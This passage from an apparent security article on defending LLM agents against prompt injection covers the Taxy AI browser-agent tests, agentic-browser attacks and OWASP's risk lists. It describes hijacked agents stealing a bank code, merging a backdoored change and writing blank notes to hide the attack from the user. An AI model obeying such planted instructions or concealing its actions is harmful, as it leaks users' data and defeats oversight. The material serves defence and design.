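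A narrow task helps because the developer knows in advance which values an attacker might want to change. Suppose an agent's only job is to email a user's free times to John. The developer can write John's address into the program and let the agent read event times but not descriptions, a restriction Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest for their booking assistant. A stranger's invitation could still make an hour look busy, but it could not add a sentence to the email.

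This approach suits jobs such as routing requests or scoring applications, where a fixed format can hold everything the agent needs. It suits a coding assistant much less well, because programmers want it to read explanations and examples written by strangers. In the safest design Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider, the assistant receives only a strictly formatted description of the functions in outside code, with names limited to perhaps 30 characters. They acknowledge that this makes the assistant less useful.

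## Agent privileges, human confirmation and the comparison with OWASP

Capitella's preference for narrow agents follows a 2024 experiment with a very broad one. His team at WithSecure attacked Taxy AI, an open-source browser extension that lets a language model operate the user's browser. They chose this research prototype because they could read all its code and did not want to single out a commercial product.

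### The browser agent demonstration

Taxy AI works in a loop:

1. The extension simplifies the current web page and numbers its buttons and text fields.
2. It sends the result to the model, together with the user's task and a record of earlier steps.
3. The model replies with a short note on its reasoning and one action, either clicking on something or typing into a field.
4. The extension carries out the action and starts again with the changed page.

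No one approves the agent's actions. It can click and type, which covers nearly everything a person can do on a website.

In the first test, the user asked the agent to read and summarize new emails. One of them came from an attacker and contained a different task. The agent searched the mailbox for a secret bank code and emailed it to the attacker.

In the second test, the user asked the agent to review the open issues (bug reports and requests) in a GitHub repository. The attacker had posted an issue that directed the agent to a proposed code change, whose description contained further instructions in invisible characters. The agent merged the change, which contained a backdoor.

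A user could have noticed either attack by watching the screen, especially as the models of the time were slow, or by reading the agent's notes. To make the notes less revealing, the GitHub attack had the agent write one uninformative word in place of each, but the notes were Taxy AI's only memory, so without them the agent tended to lose track of the attack. WithSecure warned that agents with a separate memory, hidden from the user, would lack this accidental protection.

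### Limiting what the agent can do

In the 2025 article on agent designs, Capitella recommends that an agent's permissions never exceed the user's and cover only what the current task needs. The second limit matters more here because the user was entitled to send that email and merge that change. An agent with exactly the user's permissions could therefore do both, but one with read-only access could not have done either.

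A browser agent is hard to restrict in this way, because opening a message and sending one are both clicks. The developer has to replace the general tool with narrow ones. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* describes almost the same case. An assistant summarizes email using an add-on that can also send it, and a hostile message gets the assistant to forward private information. OWASP suggests an add-on with no send function, a login that grants read-only access, or a person who reviews each draft and presses "send". It makes sense to use the first two together, because with a read-only login the mail server will reject the request even if the add-on turns out to have a hidden send function.

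The server's refusal is a downstream check that works no matter what the model proposes. Similarly, a GitHub repository can require a second maintainer to approve every merge. O'Reilly's *Beyond Prompt Injection* states the general rule: check each proposed action against a fixed policy outside the model, regardless of why the agent proposed it. Such a policy doesn't need to detect the injection, but it does need some information about the task, because sending an email is normally allowed and a general policy would have let the agent email the bank code. Taxy AI acted through the user's own logged-in browser, so the mail server could not distinguish the agent from the user. A server can apply stricter rules to an agent only if the agent has its own login.

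Capitella also recommends sandboxing tools, for example in a container with read-only files and few permissions. This helps protect the user's computer, but it would have made little difference in either test, because the damage occurred in the mailbox and the repository, which the agent needed to access to do its job.

### Browser agents in 2026

Commercial products have since repeated the design. In January 2026 the security firm Trail of Bits described attacks on several browsers with built-in agents in *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities*. The agents reused the user's logins, so hostile text on one site could make them fetch private data from another. In a different attack, the agent silently logged the user into an account the attacker controlled, where the user might enter private information.

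University of Washington researchers examined seven such browsers and presented their results in April. They looked at the same-origin policy, a 1995 rule that stops one website from reading another, even when one is embedded in the other. Four of the browsers created ways around it. The team successfully attacked ChatGPT Atlas and found the conditions for similar attacks in Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Perplexity Comet.

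The browsers that gave their agents fewer permissions were generally safer, which supports Capitella's advice. The evidence is limited, since the seven products differ in many ways besides permissions and the team completed an attack on only one. Firefox AI Mode was the least risky browser but also had the most limited capabilities, and the researchers see no clear way to solve the problems while keeping what the other browsers can do. Training models to resist injection better would make these attacks less likely to succeed, but it would not restore a barrier that the browser has removed.

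Trail of Bits proposes extending the same-origin policy to agents. The browser would list every site and file whose content had entered the conversation. If the list were empty, the agent could contact any address. If it held one site, the agent could contact only that site, and if it held several, the agent could contact none. This resembles the source-counting rule in Capitella's code, but that rule blocks the model call rather than the outgoing request.

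The proposal would have stopped the cross-site attacks but not the theft of the bank code, because the hostile email, the code and the "send" button all belonged to the same webmail site. Trail of Bits reports a comparable attack on Instagram. A direct message led the agent to collect the user's contact names or parts of other messages, and the data could leave through Instagram's own chat. Any site that displays text from strangers needs boundaries within the site, such as a separate label for each message.

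### Human confirmation

WithSecure's 2024 article called a person's approval before every action the "gold standard" of defence, since nothing else was bulletproof. Taxy AI offered no such option, though some newer agents had a step-by-step mode. Capitella was already less strict on Practical AI that year, suggesting that either a person or downstream checks could verify tool use. The 2025 article calls confirmation a "crucial safety net" for high-stakes actions. To avoid confirmation fatigue, in which people approve requests out of habit because there are so many, Capitella advises grouping approvals and describing the proposed actions briefly and clearly.

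The browser agent shows why asking users to approve every step doesn't work. To send one email, it has to open a blank message, fill in the recipient, subject and text, and click "send". The user has to approve each step, though only the last can do any harm. If an agent asks for approval 50 times a day and one request in a thousand is hostile, the user will approve harmless requests for about 20 days, on average, before a hostile one arrives.

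Grouping actions for confirmation reduces the number of requests but can hide a bad action among good ones. It is safest when the actions are of one kind, such as archiving 30 newsletters.

Neither Capitella nor Trail of Bits gives a measured approval rate, so how quickly people stop paying attention is a matter of judgement. Trail of Bits expects users to accept long previews blindly, which it calls "security theater", but considers previews an effective layer of protection for short content.

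A person can judge a request well when it shows something they already know. Someone who asked for a summary and then sees a request to email a bank code to a stranger has every reason to refuse. The decision is much harder when the user lacks the relevant fact:

- If an attacker has changed an email address in a document, a user who never saw the correct address has nothing to compare it with.
- In the bookshop experiment, a clerk approving refunds would have seen an ordinary order with a false date.
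- Approving a code change means reading the code, and whoever wrote the backdoor will have tried to make it look harmless.

The confirmation request must also be reliable. If a hijacked model writes the summary that the user approves, the attacker can influence that summary. Ordinary program code should therefore build the request from the actual recipient, amount and text. Trail of Bits similarly recommends that previews show the exact text the model receives, including anything invisible on the original page.

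Claude Code's auto mode spares the user many of these decisions, but it leaves them to a judge model instead.

### OWASP's current lists

OWASP published the current edition of its Top 10 for LLM Applications on 3 August (OWASP, 2026). It had released a separate Top 10 for Agentic Applications the previous December (OWASP, 2025). The application list covers a model that serves as one component of a program, and the agentic list covers a model that acts, with tools and a memory that lasts between sessions. The security company Invicti explains this division in *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026).

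OWASP's numbering has changed, which can mislead anyone using older documents. LLM06 meant Excessive Agency in 2025 but now means Unbounded Consumption, the risk of runaway computing costs. According to Respan's *OWASP LLM Top 10* (2026), OWASP gave three quarters of the weight in the new ranking to a vote of practitioners and a quarter to 6,639 real incidents it had classified. Excessive Agency rose from sixth to third, and Improper Output Handling fell from fifth to tenth.

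Prompt injection stayed first in OWASP's top ten because of the vote. On incident counts alone, it would have dropped off the list. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) reports OWASP's explanation that teams work hard to defend against injection, so fewer successful attacks reach public databases. That is plausible, but the low count can't confirm it. Victims may not notice an injection, the resulting leak may be recorded under another category, or practitioners may overrate the risk.

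### A list of risks or a set of controls

Capitella told Practical AI that the OWASP Top 10 is structured as a list of risks, whereas the canvas is a set of controls.

This fairly describes how OWASP arranges its material, but OWASP also prescribes many controls. *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling* lists seven measures, starting with the advice to treat the model "as any other user". The Excessive Agency entry lists eight, plus two that only limit the damage. Both entries are later than Capitella's interview. OWASP's catalogue *General controls* also includes governance measures, such as a company-wide AI programme. In September, OWASP (2026) announced that it had been given the Agent Control Standard, which is for enforcing controls while an agent runs.

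Capitella and OWASP agree on most individual controls. The OWASP column below follows the 2025 entries on output handling and excessive agency, except where it mentions 2026.

| Control | Capitella | OWASP |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the model | Treat it as untrusted | Treat it as any other user |
| Displayed output | Approved links and images, encoding, Content Security Policy | Encoding, Content Security Policy; in 2026, also programs that fetch linked content automatically |
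| Tools and permissions | Only what the task needs, never more than the user has | Fewest tools, functions and permissions, in the user's own context |
| Human approval | High-stakes actions, with few and clear requests | High-impact actions |
| Downstream checks | Verify requests independently | Check every request against policy |
| Rate limits | Slow down an attacker's search | Limit damage without preventing it |
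| Repeated attacks | Suspend the user automatically | Log, monitor and respond |
| Agent designs | Working code for six patterns | A reference to Willison's dual LLM pattern |

The arrangement still matters to developers. OWASP covers the email assistant's link handling, read-only tools and spending limits under three separate entries, while the canvas puts them on one page, at the points where data enters and leaves the model.

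Capitella and OWASP used to differ most clearly on prompt injection. OWASP's 2025 defences, as described by SC Media, begin with instructions that constrain the model's behaviour. Capitella gives such instructions little weight, and said on Practical AI that a developer should never rely on a model to obey a prohibition. OWASP's 2026 edition is much closer to his view, and Invicti quotes its advice to "Stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled." According to Infosecurity Magazine, OWASP now considers it most effective to assume that attackers will eventually get past the model's instructions, and to limit what the model may do and what its output can reach.

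OWASP's new ranking puts Improper Output Handling last, whereas Capitella starts with the output. This apparent disagreement is mostly about definitions, because Capitella counts an agent's proposed actions as output, while OWASP covers harmful actions under Excessive Agency, now third. OWASP also broadened the output entry while lowering its rank. Invicti notes that the entry now covers the automatic loading of outside content, which the image-link attack relies on.

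OWASP's incident data give Capitella's first rule some extra support. According to Respan, misinformation ranked near the bottom of the vote but near the top of the incident record, so checking a model's output is worthwhile even when nobody is attacking the model.

The WithSecure article on browser agents cites the OWASP Top 10, and OWASP lists Capitella as a speaker at its June 2026 conference in Vienna.

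### What OWASP covers beyond the canvas

The agentic list covers the kind of attack that Capitella's team carried out on Taxy AI. Giskard (2025), a company that tests AI systems, gives all ten entries, and the first three are Agent Goal Hijack, Tool Misuse and Exploitation, and Identity and Privilege Abuse. The bank code theft involved all three, because the agent took on a new goal, used a legitimate "send" button to pursue it, and acted as the user. OWASP's example of goal hijacking is EchoLeak, a flaw that let a single email make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak a user's data.

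OWASP recommends "least agency", which TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* describes as giving an agent only the autonomy it needs for safe, bounded tasks. Capitella's specialized agents follow the same principle. OWASP's list also includes Human-Agent Trust Exploitation, in which the target can be the person who approves an action.

Another entry, Memory and Context Poisoning, raises a problem for Capitella's source labels. The University of Washington team found that some browser agents mixed information from different sites, probably because they were compressing their memories. An agent might ignore a hostile instruction at first, but store the text and later treat it as its own knowledge. Source tracking would prevent this only if the agent kept the labels when it compressed its memory.

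The largest gap in the canvas is in risks that arise before anyone uses the application. OWASP has entries on data and model poisoning and on the supply chain, meaning the models, data and software that a developer obtains from others. Respan points out that a poisoned model can behave normally until a particular trigger appears, so it passes routine tests. The canvas still offers some protection, because an output check can block an unapproved link regardless of why the model wrote it. It offers much less against a compromised tool, such as an email add-on that secretly copies messages to an attacker. The add-on runs outside the model, so no check on the model's output will catch it. A developer needs to verify where the add-on came from and restrict its network access.
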